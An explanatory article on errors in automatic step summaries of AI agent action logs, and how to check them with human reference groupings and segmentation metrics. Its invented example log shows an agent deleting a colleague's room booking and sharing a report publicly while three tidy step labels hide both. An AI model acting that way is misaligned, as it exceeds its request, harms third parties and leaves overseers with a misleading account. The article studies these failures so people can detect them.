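# Errors in automatically grouped summaries of computer action logs, and how to check for them

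## How a computer action log becomes a list of steps, and where errors enter

An action log is a time-ordered record of the individual events by which a person or program operates a computer, such as clicks, keystrokes, commands, and calls to other software. Researchers in human-computer interaction have long collected these logs to see where people struggle with an interface. More recently, logs have also been used with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that operate a computer to carry out a user's request. The log is the main evidence of what the agent did, but few users read it raw. Instead, software divides the log into steps, each a group of events with one short label, and shows users the list of labels. This division of the whole log is called a grouping, and the point where one step ends and the next begins is called a boundary.

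A log's contents depend on the software that records it. *A Reference Data Model for Process-Related User Interaction Logs* (2022) defines a user interaction as an action plus a target object, such as a click and the button clicked. A timestamp is common but optional, and the target belongs to a hierarchy that runs from single interface elements up to the application and the system. An agent's log can also contain nested decisions, tool calls, responses and delegations to other agents. *Annotrace* (2026), a workbench for annotating such logs, needs adapters to convert six formats into one. Logs often omit the purpose of an action. A person's log doesn't record why she clicked. An agent typically writes some text with each action, which may state an intent, but that is only the agent's own account of what it was about to do.

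People see steps instead of the full log mainly because logs are long. The 38 recorded sessions of human work in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged 68 minutes and about 1,300 events each. Agents' logs are shorter but still long to read. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), an evaluation of computer-use agents, a run averages 55.1 events and a task 9.2 subgoals, or roughly six events per subgoal. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people reviewing an agent's work found the full record verbose and repetitive, but a summary of the process could hide errors in its execution.

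### An invented log of sixteen events

The log below and its grouping are invented. Later references to "the example log" mean this one. A user asks an agent to book a room for Thursday at 3 pm and send Dana the Q3 report. The agent produces sixteen events, which a program groups into three steps.

| Event | What the agent did | Label of the automatic step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the calendar | Booked Room 4B |
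| 2 | Went to Thursday | Booked Room 4B |
| 3 | Clicked 15:00 | Booked Room 4B |
| 4 | Chose Room 4B | Booked Room 4B |
| 5 | Switched to Files | Booked Room 4B |
| 6 | Searched "Q3 report" | Booked Room 4B |
| 7 | Returned to the calendar, where a notice reads that the room is taken | Booked Room 4B |
| 8 | Clicked "Replace existing booking", which deleted a colleague's booking | Booked Room 4B |
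| 9 | Saved | Booked Room 4B |
| 10 | Opened the report's sharing dialog | Shared the report with Dana |
| 11 | Typed Dana's address without confirming it | Shared the report with Dana |
| 12 | Set access to "Anyone with the link" | Shared the report with Dana |
| 13 | Copied the link | Shared the report with Dana |
| 14 | Opened a new message to Dana | Emailed Dana the link |
| 15 | Pasted the link | Emailed Dana the link |
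| 16 | Sent the message | Emailed Dana the link |

The user sees three lines that all match the request, but a colleague has lost a room and anyone with the link can open the report.

### From event to displayed step

A grouping program has to decide what each event did, where each step begins and ends, what to call each step and how to show the result. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MAP (Multi-level Action Parsing), which makes most of these decisions explicit. MAP is a tool for researchers who compare how sighted people, blind people and agents do the same tasks, not a display for users, but its four linked levels make it a good concrete case. Nobody has run MAP on the example log, so the last column gives labels that it could plausibly assign to event 8.

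| MAP level | What it records | How MAP assigns it | Event 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | The mouse or keyboard input | Rule | Primary click |
| Functions and consequences | What the input did, to which element, and what changed | Rule for the function; language model, choosing from fixed lists, for the elements and the consequence | Select a button; consequence "delete" or "confirm" |
| Methods | The procedure, the thing it concerns and the type of application | Language model; fixed lists for procedure and application type, free wording for the thing | Add, Room 4B booking, in a website |
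| Goals | The intended outcome | Language model, free wording | Book a room for Thursday |

At the lowest level, MAP's rules count a click as "select" every time and pointing as "navigate". The meaning of a key press depends on context. Shift+H types a capital letter in a text field but jumps to a heading when a screen reader is running, so MAP checks the focused element and the screen reader's state, and it has a dictionary of about 400 shortcuts. *AgentLens* (2026), a rule-based system that grades the runs of coding agents, also uses context. It counts reading a test file as exploration before the agent has edited any code and as verification afterwards.

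Consequences are harder to identify, since a log may record a click but not what it changed. MAP's language model infers the consequence from the recorded event, the window title, neighbouring events and similar context, without screenshots, and outputs "unknown" if there is too little evidence. Jiang and colleagues instead give a vision-language model the screenshots from before and after each event and allow it to use only what is visible in them. In their example, the model describes a bare click at coordinates (1900.8, 29.5) as bringing a particular application to the foreground. For event 8, a model can infer that a booking disappeared if the log stores the button's text. If the log stores only coordinates, the deletion is visible only in the screenshots, if at all. MAP's format also has room for only one consequence per event. Event 8 both removes one booking and confirms another, so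 if the model records only the confirmation, the deletion is lost before any grouping takes place.

Even the text in a log can be wrong at this stage. In one run that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed, the log listed three items as added to a shopping cart, but the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log. A grouping based on that entry would repeat the mistake even if its step boundaries were correct.

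MAP's language model then decides the segment boundaries and the method labels together, in one pass over the log. It is instructed to start a new segment when the objective or the completed outcome changes, or when the active application or webpage changes, but not for menus, dialogs, retries or corrections. Setup, recovery and confirmation events take the label of the procedure they support. This last rule is sensible, because a list with a line for every dialog box would be nearly as long as the log. But it can also leave event 8 out of the list, because clicking "Replace existing booking" is a recovery from a booking conflict and so takes the label of the booking. When Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues inspected cases where MAP and a human annotator disagreed about methods, most of the disagreements were about where the segments began and ended.

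Programs use different information to place boundaries. MAP leaves out the task description. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which groups an agent's events in order to score them for training, has a model divide the run using the user's instruction and the text the agent wrote at each event. It uses screenshots only later, for the scoring. A model that doesn't see the request can't tell which changes nobody asked for. A model that relies on the request and the agent's own words may group events by what was supposed to happen instead of what did. For example, if the agent wrote "finalizing the booking" at event 8, the grouping will probably follow that description.

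Both systems also require each step or task to be an unbroken run of events (the contiguity assumption). In MAP, a top-level goal must cover consecutive segments. On the example log, MAP's rules would cut at event 5, where the agent leaves the calendar for Files, and at event 7, where it returns. The goal of booking a room would then have to include events 5 and 6 along with 1–4 and 7–9, or the booking would have to appear twice. Jiang and colleagues drop the assumption for tasks. They first divide the log into short activities and then assign each activity to a task, which may have gaps. They criticize ordinary language-model summaries for blending concurrent tasks.

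The model then has to name the step. MAP's list of methods has thirteen entries, among them "open", "edit", "add" and "search", plus "unknown". MAP uses a fixed list so that researchers can count the same procedure across thousands of logs. But the list has no "delete", "share" or "send". "Delete" appears only one level down, as a consequence, so even a model that reads event 8 correctly can't name its method "delete". The instructions tell the model to choose the closest listed method and to use "unknown" when none applies, so it may choose a similar method that doesn't quite fit. MAP lets the model word goals freely, which removes that limit but creates the risk that the model will write the outcome such events usually lead to, whether or not the log shows it.

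Labels can also stay close to the logged events. The HexDocs page *ClaudeCode.Message.ToolUseSummaryMessage*, third-party documentation for software that works with the coding agent Claude Code, gives "Read 3 files and edited 1 file" as a sample summary. This tells a reader little about the purpose of the work, but the reader can check both counts against the log.

The same message carries the identifiers of the tool calls that the summary covers, so an interface can let the reader unfold a step into its events. In Magentic-UI, the agent interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, plan steps collapse into summaries, and an icon beside an action leads to its screenshot. Even people who know a tool well disagree about how much it should fold away. On Hacker News in early 2026, a user of Claude Code complained that recent updates made it harder to see which files the agent was reading,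 which he had relied on to know when to interrupt. The developer who posts as bcherny replied that the verbose mode still showed the full paths. Unfolding helps only readers who have a reason to do it, and nothing about the line "Booked Room 4B" suggests that they should check the events behind it.

### Four errors in the example grouping

The grouping has no boundary between events 4 and 5, although the agent stopped working on the calendar there and began to look for the report. This is under-segmentation, which means merging what people would count as several steps into one. A single missed boundary is the smallest case. A rule that starts a new step at every change of application would have found this boundary, but it would miss a change of purpose within one application, such as when an agent finishes one email and starts an unrelated one.

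The missing boundary has also merged two tasks. Events 5 and 6 belong to sending the report, but the grouping puts them under booking the room. The two tasks are interleaved, meaning that their events alternate in the log because the agent switched back and forth. Adding boundaries at 5 and 7 would separate the events but would not show which of the resulting pieces belong together, which takes a further decision. The merge makes the work harder to check. If Dana received the wrong version of the report, a reviewer would need to look at the search at event 6, which is filed under booking the room.

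"Shared the report with Dana" has reasonable boundaries, since events 10–13 all take place in or around one sharing dialog. The label is wrong because it names the usual purpose of such a dialog. The agent typed Dana's address but never confirmed it, which gave her no access. Instead, the agent opened the report to anyone with the link and copied that link. Dana could read the report only after event 16, using a link that works for anyone who receives it.

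The most serious of the four errors is that a true label hides a deletion. The agent did book Room 4B, but it deleted a colleague's booking to do so. That deletion, event 8, is a consequential action, meaning one that is hard to undo or that affects money, access, data or other people. It is also a side effect, meaning a change the task did not call for, because the user asked for a room but not for that particular one. Event 12 is consequential too, since it changed who can read the report. Better step boundaries would not reveal the deletion. If events 7–9 were a separate step labeled "Finished booking Room 4B", the boundaries would be right and the tasks would be kept apart, but the label would still omit the deletion.

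### Omission and error

Leaving events out of a summary isn't an error in itself, but inventing details is. A three-line summary can't include all sixteen events, and someone who asked for a room doesn't need to know that the agent clicked on 15:00. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for marking the important points in an agent's run. It tells the model to ignore stretches where the agent was stuck and not to invent interface details that the record doesn't support.

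Some omissions mislead as badly as a false statement, and a rule for what to keep can produce them systematically. *CORE* (2026), a method for training agents from demonstrations, keeps only the events that contribute substantially to the task goal. That is reasonable for training, but in a summary for users the same rule would drop an unrequested purchase because it did not serve the goal. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) calls for a dedicated pass over the whole run to find unrequested actions, such as adding extra items to a cart or enrolling in services, because no checklist written beforehand can foresee every case.

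A workable test for an omission is to put the missing event back and ask whether the reader would believe something different about the outcome, or do something about it. Restoring event 3 changes nothing. Restoring event 8 would lead most users to apologize to the colleague right away. Event 12 is less clear, because a user whose report is public anyway may not care, while one whose report holds unpublished figures will want the link closed at once. Whether an omission is harmful therefore depends on the reader and the stakes, and a checker needs some prior idea of which events matter. A checker can identify a false label without that judgement. Any summary could leave out that the agent never confirmed Dana's address, since nothing came of it, but the label "Shared the report with Dana" turns that detail into a checkable claim, and event 11 shows that the claim is false regardless of who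 is reading.

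## Making a human reference, and how far people agree on where steps begin

The missing boundary after event 4 in the example grouping is an error only if people would put one there. To find out, an evaluator can ask people to divide the log themselves and score the automatic grouping against this reference grouping. The evaluator has to choose annotators, decide what they see, write their instructions (the codebook) and measure how far they agree. The codebook needs the most care, because two sensible definitions of a step can give quite different references for the same log.

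### Two definitions of a step

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues made a reference for MAP that covers 30 logs and 2,342 events. Their annotators divided the logs by the same rules as MAP. A step is an unbroken run of events that apply one method to one object in one container (a type of application or document). A new step starts when the method, object, container or active interface changes. To show the intended size of a step, MAP's instructions divide the task of adding a video to a slide deck into four steps: opening the folder, copying the video, opening the presentation and pasting the video in.

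Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, grouped actions for a different reason: to measure how efficiently agents carry out the 369 tasks of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. They had found that calls to large models take up most of an agent's time, so they grouped actions whenever a single screenshot is enough to carry out all of them correctly. For example, clicking a text field, typing and pressing Enter can form one group. Their conference slides give another example, ticking "black & white" in a print dialog and then clicking print. Grouping helps least where actions keep opening new windows. It shortens the average task from 13.6 single actions to 5.9 groups in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, but only from 9.6 to 8.8 in the email program Thunderbird.

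On the example log these definitions put boundaries in different places. MAP's rules put a boundary after event 4 and none inside the sharing dialog. The screenshot rule could easily do the opposite. If the icon for Files was visible while the agent chose the room, the agent needs only one look at the screen for events 4 and 5, so they belong together. Opening the sharing dialog at event 10 brings up new controls, so the agent needs another look before event 11, which starts a new group. The screenshot rule is good for counting model calls, but a reference built on it can't show whether a summary separates the booking from the report. Anyone who uses an existing human-made dataset as a reference should read its grouping rule first.

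### What the codebook has to settle

Even with a definition, annotators will disagree about events that lead from one step to the next. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues describe a user who opens the "Save As" dialog to change a file's format. Opening the dialog could belong to the earlier step of opening the file or the later step of converting it. The example log has similar events at 5, 7 and 10. It matters little which step the codebook assigns these events to, as long as it sets a rule, for instance that the event which leaves one application for another always begins the new step.

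Dialogs, retries and corrections are harder to decide on. An annotator who follows MAP's rule for these would leave the deletion at event 8 inside the booking, and an automatic grouping that does the same would match the reference perfectly. It seems better to have annotators place boundaries by the ordinary rule and flag consequential actions in a separate column. If they gave each of these actions its own step instead, the boundaries would also depend on judgements of importance, and an evaluator couldn't tell from a low score whether the grouping had the boundaries or the importance wrong.

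The codebook also needs a rule on whether a step may have gaps. If it may, annotators need to add a task name to each piece, which takes little effort during annotation but is tedious to do afterward.

What annotators see also affects where they place boundaries. For one of their three datasets, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues gave annotators the log with video and audio of the session. The other two had no video, so annotators used the log with the observations and reasoning recorded for each action. An agent's stated reasons help when the log has little detail, but they can mislead both annotators and grouping programs. If both read the same text, they may agree because it misled them in the same way. A safer procedure is to have annotators place boundaries from the log and screenshots first, then show them the agent's reasons and record any changes they make. Annotators shouldn't see the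 automatic grouping until they finish.

Annotators don't need to be experts in the task, since experiments on how people divide activity have found much the same results for familiar and unfamiliar tasks. If the summary is meant for ordinary users, people who resemble them are better annotators than the developers of the grouping software, who know its rules and may reproduce them. The number of annotators varies across published studies. Abhyankar and colleagues used two graduate students, who checked each other's work until they reached a consensus and then performed the recorded actions to confirm them. This check shows that the actions complete the tasks, but not that another pair of students would have grouped them in the same way. When only two annotators disagree, there is no way to tell whose grouping is unusual, so three is a sensible minimum for at least part of the sample.

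### How people divide activity when nobody gives them rules

A human reference would be of little use if people divided activity arbitrarily. Psychologists have studied how people divide activity since the 1970s, when Darren Newtson asked people to watch a film of someone performing an activity and press a button whenever one meaningful unit ended and another began. The instruction is vague, but observers agree fairly well with each other, and with themselves when they repeat the task. They can also mark larger or smaller units when asked.

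Zacks and Tversky (2001), in *Event structure in perception and conception*, compare events with physical objects, which also have parts. If an activity is made up of smaller ones, a person marking large units should place boundaries where a person marking small units also places them. Zacks, Tversky and Iyer (2001), in *Perceiving, remembering, and communicating structure in events*, tested this with familiar activities such as making a bed, and found that the boundaries of large units tended to fall on boundaries of small ones. In observers' descriptions of what they had marked, the person in the film usually moved on to a different object when a new large unit began, and did something different to the same object when a new small unit began.

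In *Understanding and Developing Models for Detecting and Differentiating Breakpoints during Interactive Tasks*, Iqbal and Bailey (2007) studied how people divide computer work into steps, because they wanted software to hold back notifications until a person reached a natural pause. Six people recorded at least an hour of their own work on their own computers. Two wrote documents, two edited images and two programmed. Then 24 observers, eight for each kind of work, watched the screen recordings, marked coarse, medium and fine boundaries, and typed a reason for each.

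The observers made 3,074 marks. Coarse boundaries were mostly switches to or from something unrelated to the main work, such as email or a music player. Medium boundaries came with a switch to a related application or another document, or with a large shift of focus inside one document. Fine boundaries followed smaller pieces of work, such as a finished copy and paste. Observers marked nothing smaller, such as the end of a sentence or a move between fields in a dialog, because people type, point and correct too quickly there to leave a visible break. So people without special instructions would probably put no boundary inside the sharing dialog of the example log, and the change of access at event 12 would stay in the middle of a step even in a good human reference.

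Iqbal and Bailey measured agreement by dividing the recordings into ten-second windows, so that two people who marked the same moment a few seconds apart would count as agreeing. In all six recordings the observers marked certain windows far more often than chance would produce, but their agreement was partial. A boundary counted as "true" only if enough observers had marked it, from two to five of the eight depending on the recording and the grain. Only 445 boundaries, about a quarter of the candidates, met this threshold. Two votes were usually enough for a fine boundary, so six of the eight observers might not have marked a "true" one.

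The people who had done the work later marked boundaries in their own recordings, and a number of these did not match the observers' boundaries. Iqbal and Bailey had trained statistical models on the observers' marks. For medium and fine boundaries, the models predicted the marks of one person who edited images with 85.7% accuracy and those of one programmer with 14%. So someone who knows what the work was for may divide it differently from someone watching. When an agent does the work, the closest equivalent to the person who knows its purpose is the user who made the request, and some researchers build references from users' own statements of what they were trying to do.

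These results don't fully transfer to agents. Observers use changes of tempo as a cue, and a person who pauses has often just finished something. But an agent may pause only because its model is computing the next action. For agents' logs, it is therefore better to measure agreement at each gap between consecutive events than at each second.

### Agreement on the example log

Sixteen events have fifteen gaps in which a boundary can fall. Suppose that three annotators, as invented as the log, mark them as follows.

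| Annotator | Boundaries after events | Steps | Kappa with Annotator 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 6, 9, 13 | 5 | – |
| 2 | 4, 6, 9 | 4 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 4, 6, 10, 13 | 5 | 0.66 |

Annotators 1 and 2 make the same decision at 14 of the 15 gaps, or 93%. That figure overstates their agreement, because most gaps have no boundary. Someone who marked nothing would match Annotator 1 at 11 gaps, or 73%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching decisions and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each annotator placed the same number of boundaries at random. Annotator 1 marks 4 of the 15 gaps and Annotator 2 marks 3. By chance they would both mark a given gap with probability 4/15 × 3/15 and both leave it unmarked with probability 11/15 × 12/15, so *p*ₑ is 0.64. Kappa is then (0.933 − 0.64) / 0.36, or 0.81, compared with 0 for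 someone who marked nothing.

Annotator 3 found as many boundaries as Annotator 1 and placed one of them differently, a single event late. This counts as two disagreements when calculating kappa, a missing boundary after event 9 and an extra one after event 10. Observed agreement drops to 13 of 15, chance agreement is 0.61, and kappa is 0.66. A boundary misplaced by one event therefore lowers kappa more than a boundary left out. It would lower kappa just as much if it were three events away, because kappa doesn't depend on distance. Iqbal and Bailey's ten-second windows are one way to allow for near misses, and some of the scores for automatic groupings allow for them too.

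Kappa also varies widely on a log this short, where omitting one boundary lowers it from 1 to 0.81, so it is better to pool the gaps of many logs before calculating it. Three annotators also give three pairs to report. Annotators 2 and 3 reach only 0.44 with each other, and the mean of the three pairs is 0.64. An evaluator who had hired only Annotators 1 and 2 would have reported 0.81 for the same log and instructions.

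### What MAP's agreement figure leaves open

In the pilot for MAP's reference, two researchers independently annotated three logs with 249 events. They revised the instructions where they had disagreed until kappa reached 0.79, conventionally considered substantial agreement. One of them then annotated the other 27 logs alone, taking about 25 minutes per log.

This procedure is respectable, but the 0.79 does not measure agreement on boundaries. It covers 1,245 labels in five fields, and three of those fields describe single events: the element the user acted on, the consequence, and the element where the consequence appeared. The other two, method and container, reflect boundaries to some extent, because every event in a step gets the same values for them. But they can miss a disagreement completely. If a user opens two files in a row from the same folder, one annotator may count two steps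 and the other may count one, yet both will have written "open" and "file explorer" beside every event. Only the name of the object would show the difference, and the figure excludes it because it is free text.

The figure also comes from the same logs the researchers used to revise their instructions, and they report no second measurement on new logs. All three pilot logs came from the dataset with video and audio, so nobody has measured how well two people agree when they have only text. AgentSynth, one of the text-only datasets, had by far the longest logs, at about 196 events each. MAP's method labels matched the annotator's on 63.4% of events there, the lowest share for any of the three datasets. MAP may do worse on long logs, but a tired annotator may too, and with only one annotator there is no way to tell which explains the lower match.

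Agreement on boundaries matters because, of the 136 method errors that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues inspected, only 6.6% matched their annotation's boundaries but had a different label. They acknowledge that another reasonable annotation may sometimes differ from theirs. Having a second person annotate six of the remaining logs, chosen at random, would have added about two and a half hours of work and allowed a separate kappa for boundaries.

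### Mistakes and differences of grain

An evaluator can't tell from kappa alone what kind of disagreement there is. Annotator 2 put no boundary after event 13, so events 10–16 form one step, which could be labeled "Sent Dana the report". That description is reasonable, only coarser than Annotator 1's. Annotator 3's boundary after event 10 is harder to defend, because it puts opening the report's sharing dialog at the end of the room-booking step. Annotator 3 probably marked the boundary one line too late by mistake.

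The finding that coarse boundaries fall on fine ones suggests checking whether one annotator's boundaries all appear among the other's. Annotator 2's boundaries are all among Annotator 1's, as they should be if the two differ only in how finely they divide the log. Suppose a fourth annotator divides the log more finely, marking boundaries after events 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15. Annotator 4's kappa with Annotator 1 is only 0.48, close to the 0.44 between Annotators 2 and 3. But Annotator 4 keeps all of Annotator 1's boundaries and adds four, while Annotators 2 and 3 disagree about where the booking ends.

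When the boundaries cross like this, an annotator may have made a mistake, or the annotators may have been using different definitions of a step, as MAP and *OSWorld-Human* do. Their reasons usually make clear which it was, so it helps to collect a brief reason for each boundary, as Iqbal and Bailey did. It also helps to have everyone mark the log twice, once coarsely and once finely, because a disagreement between two people's coarse markings isn't due to one of them dividing the log more finely.

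Annotators should discuss slips. Annotator 3 would presumably move the boundary on seeing the line again, which would improve the reference. The evaluator should still report the kappa from before the discussion, because afterward it will be close to 1 even if the instructions are poor. If many slips are of one kind, the codebook is probably the cause, and the evaluator should revise it and test the new version on fresh logs.

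Discussion is a poor way to settle differences in how finely annotators divide a log into steps. Annotators 1 and 2 could be persuaded to agree on one answer, but the choice between four steps and five would then depend on who argued better, and the evaluator would later mark down a program for choosing the other. It is better to keep both references and accept a grouping that matches either. However, each added reference makes the test easier to pass, and a careless one makes bad groupings look acceptable. If Annotator 3's uncorrected version stayed in the set, a program that grouped the sharing dialog with the booking would get full marks. The evaluator should therefore correct annotators' mistakes before deciding how many references to keep.

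With more annotators, the evaluator can weight each boundary by the share of people who marked it. For the first three annotators, the boundaries after events 4 and 6 get a weight of 1, those after 9 and 13 get two thirds, and the stray one after 10 gets one third. A program then loses the most points for missing a boundary that everyone marked. Weighting keeps information that a cutoff discards. Iqbal and Bailey set their cutoff at the average number of votes per marked window plus 1.65 standard deviations, rounded. For these three annotators, that cutoff is three votes, which keeps only the boundaries after 4 and 6 and drops the one between the booking and the sharing of the report. A strict cutoff suited their aim of keeping false boundaries out of training data for a statistical model. With the same cutoff in a reference for judging summaries, a program would lose no points for merging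 the booking and the report at event 9.

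## Scoring the boundaries of an automatic grouping

An evaluator can score an automatic grouping by how well its boundaries match those of a reference grouping. Most measures for this come from research on text segmentation, the task of dividing an article or a news broadcast into topics, and they work on action logs if events replace sentences. These measures penalize the same errors differently, so the choice of measure can determine which of two programs scores better.

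Three groupings of the example log show the differences when compared with the reference, Annotator 1's grouping, which has boundaries after events 4, 6, 9 and 13. The automatic grouping has boundaries only after 9 and 13, so it misses two. A finer grouping has all four and adds boundaries after 2 and 11. A shifted grouping has the right number of boundaries but puts one after event 10 instead of 9, as Annotator 3 did.

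### Counting exact matches

The simplest approach is to count the boundaries that the two groupings share. Precision is the share of the program's boundaries that are also in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's boundaries that the program found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The automatic grouping has a precision of 2/2, or 1.0, and a recall of 2/4, or 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. The finer grouping has a precision of 4/6, or 0.67, and a recall of 1.0, so its F1 is 0.80.

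Low recall means that the program merged steps, and low precision means that it split them. F1 combines the two scores, so it doesn't show which kind of error the program made. A program can also raise one score and lower the other without getting any better at finding boundaries. *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation* (Pevzner and Hearst, 2002) points out that marking more boundaries tends to raise recall and lower precision.

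*Beyond Sub-Gaussian Detector Scores* (2026), which is about finding where a text changes between human and machine writing, subtracts the program's boundary count from the reference count to show whether the program placed too few or too many. The result is +2 for the automatic grouping, −2 for the finer one and 0 for the shifted one. A program that put four boundaries in the wrong places would also score 0, so this number can only supplement the other scores.

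If several people marked the reference, recall can use the weights they gave each boundary. With the weights from the first three annotators, the automatic grouping finds boundaries with a total weight of 1.33 out of 3.67, so its weighted recall is 0.36 instead of 0.5. The score drops because everyone had marked the two boundaries it missed.

Users see steps, not boundaries, so exact-segment accuracy is also useful. It counts the reference steps that the program reproduced with both ends in the right place. The automatic grouping gets 2 of 5, matching only events 10–13 and 14–16. The shifted grouping gets 3 of 5 because a single misplaced boundary makes the steps on both sides wrong. The finer grouping also gets 3 of 5. The measure is easy to explain to non-specialists but harsh, because a step that is off by one event scores the same as a missing step.

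Exact matching has the same problem with near misses as kappa. Beeferman, Berger and Lafferty, in *Statistical Models for Text Segmentation* (1999), observed that a program whose boundaries are always off by one sentence gets lower precision and recall than one that puts a boundary everywhere. On the example log, boundaries after events 5, 7, 10 and 14 would score 0 on both precision and recall, while giving every event its own step would produce an F1 of 0.42.

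A common fix is to accept a boundary that lies within some tolerance of a reference boundary. *Beyond Sub-Gaussian Detector Scores* allows a tolerance of one position and matches boundaries one to one. Without one-to-one matching, a program could put boundaries after events 8, 9 and 10 and have all three accepted as the boundary after 9. Beeferman and colleagues thought a tolerance too forgiving, since a program that is always close gets the same score as one that is always right. This can matter more in action logs than in text. Annotator 4 put a boundary after event 11. If a program put it after 12, the change that opened the report to anyone with the link would move into the step about typing Dana's address, and a tolerance of one event would still accept the boundary. It seems best to report F1 with and without the tolerance, since the difference shows how much of the error consists of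 near misses.

### Sliding a window along the log

Beeferman and colleagues proposed a measure that gives partial credit for near misses without a fixed tolerance. Take two events a fixed distance *k* apart and ask whether they belong to the same step. Do this for every such pair in the log and count the pairs on which the program and the reference disagree:

*P*ₖ = (windows in which only one of the two groupings has a boundary) / (*N* − *k*)

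Here *N* is the number of events, and *k* is half the average length of a reference step. A lower score is better. Their printed definition gives the probability of agreement, so a perfect grouping scores 1, but their results give the probability of error, as does later work. Some papers, however, report one minus the error, so a table of scores should always state whether higher or lower is better.

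The steps in the reference average 3.2 events. Half of that is 1.6, which rounds to a window of 2, so the example log has 14 windows. The automatic grouping disagrees with the reference in the two windows that span the boundary after event 4 and the two that span the boundary after event 6, so its *P*ₖ is 4/14, or 0.29. The finer grouping also disagrees in four windows, around its extra boundaries after events 2 and 11, so it gets the same score.

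So *P*ₖ is the same for both groupings, although the automatic one merges three steps into one and the finer one splits two steps in half. Beeferman and colleagues had already proposed dividing the error into a miss rate, for windows where the reference has a boundary, and a false-alarm rate, for the other windows. The automatic grouping has a miss rate of 4 of 8 and a false-alarm rate of 0 of 6, while the finer one has 0 of 8 and 4 of 6. One of Beeferman and colleagues' programs for segmenting CNN broadcasts had a *P*ₖ of 9.5%, with a miss rate of 12.1% and a false-alarm rate of 6.8%.

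Pevzner and Hearst found several faults in *P*ₖ. A missed boundary usually makes *k* windows wrong. An extra boundary makes only as many windows wrong as its distance from the nearest reference boundary, up to *k*, which is about half as many on average. They confirmed this by simulating texts of 1,000 segments with an average length of 25 units. *P*ₖ was 0.245 when they removed half the boundaries, but only 0.128 when they added a boundary to about half the segments. *P*ₖ also depends only on whether a window contains any boundaries, not on how many. If a program splits a step right beside a true boundary, some of the windows that contain the extra boundary also contain the true one, and *P*ₖ counts them as correct.

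Their replacement, WindowDiff, compares the number of boundaries in each window:

WindowDiff = (windows in which the two groupings have different numbers of boundaries) / (*N* − *k*)

In the same simulation, WindowDiff gave 0.245 for the missing boundaries and 0.240 for the extra ones. On the example log it agrees with *P*ₖ for all three groupings, because no window contains two boundaries. If the finer grouping's last extra boundary came after event 12 instead of event 11, that boundary would add one wrong window under *P*ₖ and two under WindowDiff.

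The shifted grouping has a WindowDiff of 2/14, or 0.14, half the error of each of the other two. A grouping that left out the boundary after event 9 would also score 0.14, because with a window this small, WindowDiff penalizes a boundary placed one event late as much as a missing one. It penalizes a near miss less than a missing boundary only when steps are long enough for a wider window.

The window size must be a whole number, and papers round it differently, which can change the scores. *Beyond Sub-Gaussian Detector Scores* rounds to the nearest integer, which gives 2 here, but also reports a variant that rounds down, which gives 1, for comparison with older results. *Text Segmentation based on Semantic Word Embeddings* (2015) rounds to the nearest integer and then subtracts one, which also gives 1. With a window of 1, all three example groupings disagree with the reference in 2 windows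 of 15 and score 0.13, so the shifted grouping loses its advantage.

The window also depends on who made the reference. Annotator 4 divided the log into nine steps, and half the average length of those steps rounds to 1. If the evaluator recalculates the window for each log, the test is stricter on logs that the annotator divided more finely. It is better to calculate one window from all the reference steps together and report it with the scores.

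Errors near the ends of a log also receive a smaller penalty, because fewer windows include them. A boundary after event 15 lies in only one window, while one in the middle of the log lies in two. This hardly matters in a long article, but an action log may be short, and its last event is often the one that sends, submits or pays. A program that fails to separate that event from the preparation for it is therefore penalized only lightly. Adding *k* empty positions at each end corrects this.

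For logs with timestamps, *Problem-Oriented Segmentation and Retrieval* (2024), a study of tutoring conversations, offers a version of *P*ₖ whose window is half the average duration of a reference segment. This could suit recordings of people, whose steps may last five seconds or ten minutes. Pauses mean less in agent logs, so a window measured in events is probably safer there.

### Counting the changes needed to match

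A different family of measures asks how many changes would turn one grouping into the other. Fournier and Inkpen (2012), in *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement*, count one change for each boundary that has to be added or removed, and one for each that has to move to the neighbouring position. Segmentation Similarity is then

*S* = 1 − (changes) / (*N* − 1)

where *N* − 1 is the number of gaps in which a boundary could fall. There is no window to choose, and the result is the same whichever grouping is called the reference. But most gaps have no boundary, so *S* is high for almost anything. The automatic and finer groupings both need two changes and score 13/15, or 0.87, and the shifted one scores 0.93. The inflation gets worse as logs get longer. In a log of 196 events with a reference of 20 steps, a program that put everything into one step would score 0.90.

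A year later, Fournier (2013), in *Evaluating Text Segmentation using Boundary Edit Distance*, called these values cosmetically high and changed the denominator. Boundary Similarity counts only places where at least one of the groupings has a boundary:

*B* = 1 − (missed + extra + *w* × shifted) / (missed + extra + shifted + matched)

The weight *w* is the penalty for a near miss. In Fournier's worked example, a boundary that is one position off gets half the penalty of a missed one. His printed formula, with the same setting, would penalize both equally, so anyone who reports *B* should state the weight. With a weight of one half, the automatic grouping scores 1 − 2/4, or 0.50, the finer one 1 − 2/6, or 0.67, and the shifted one 1 − 0.5/4, or 0.88. With a full penalty, the shifted one drops to 0.75.

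| Measure | Automatic (9, 13) | Finer (2, 4, 6, 9, 11, 13) | Shifted (4, 6, 10, 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| F1, exact | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| F1, within one event | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Exact steps | 2/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| *P*ₖ (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| WindowDiff (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Segmentation Similarity | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
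| Boundary Similarity | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

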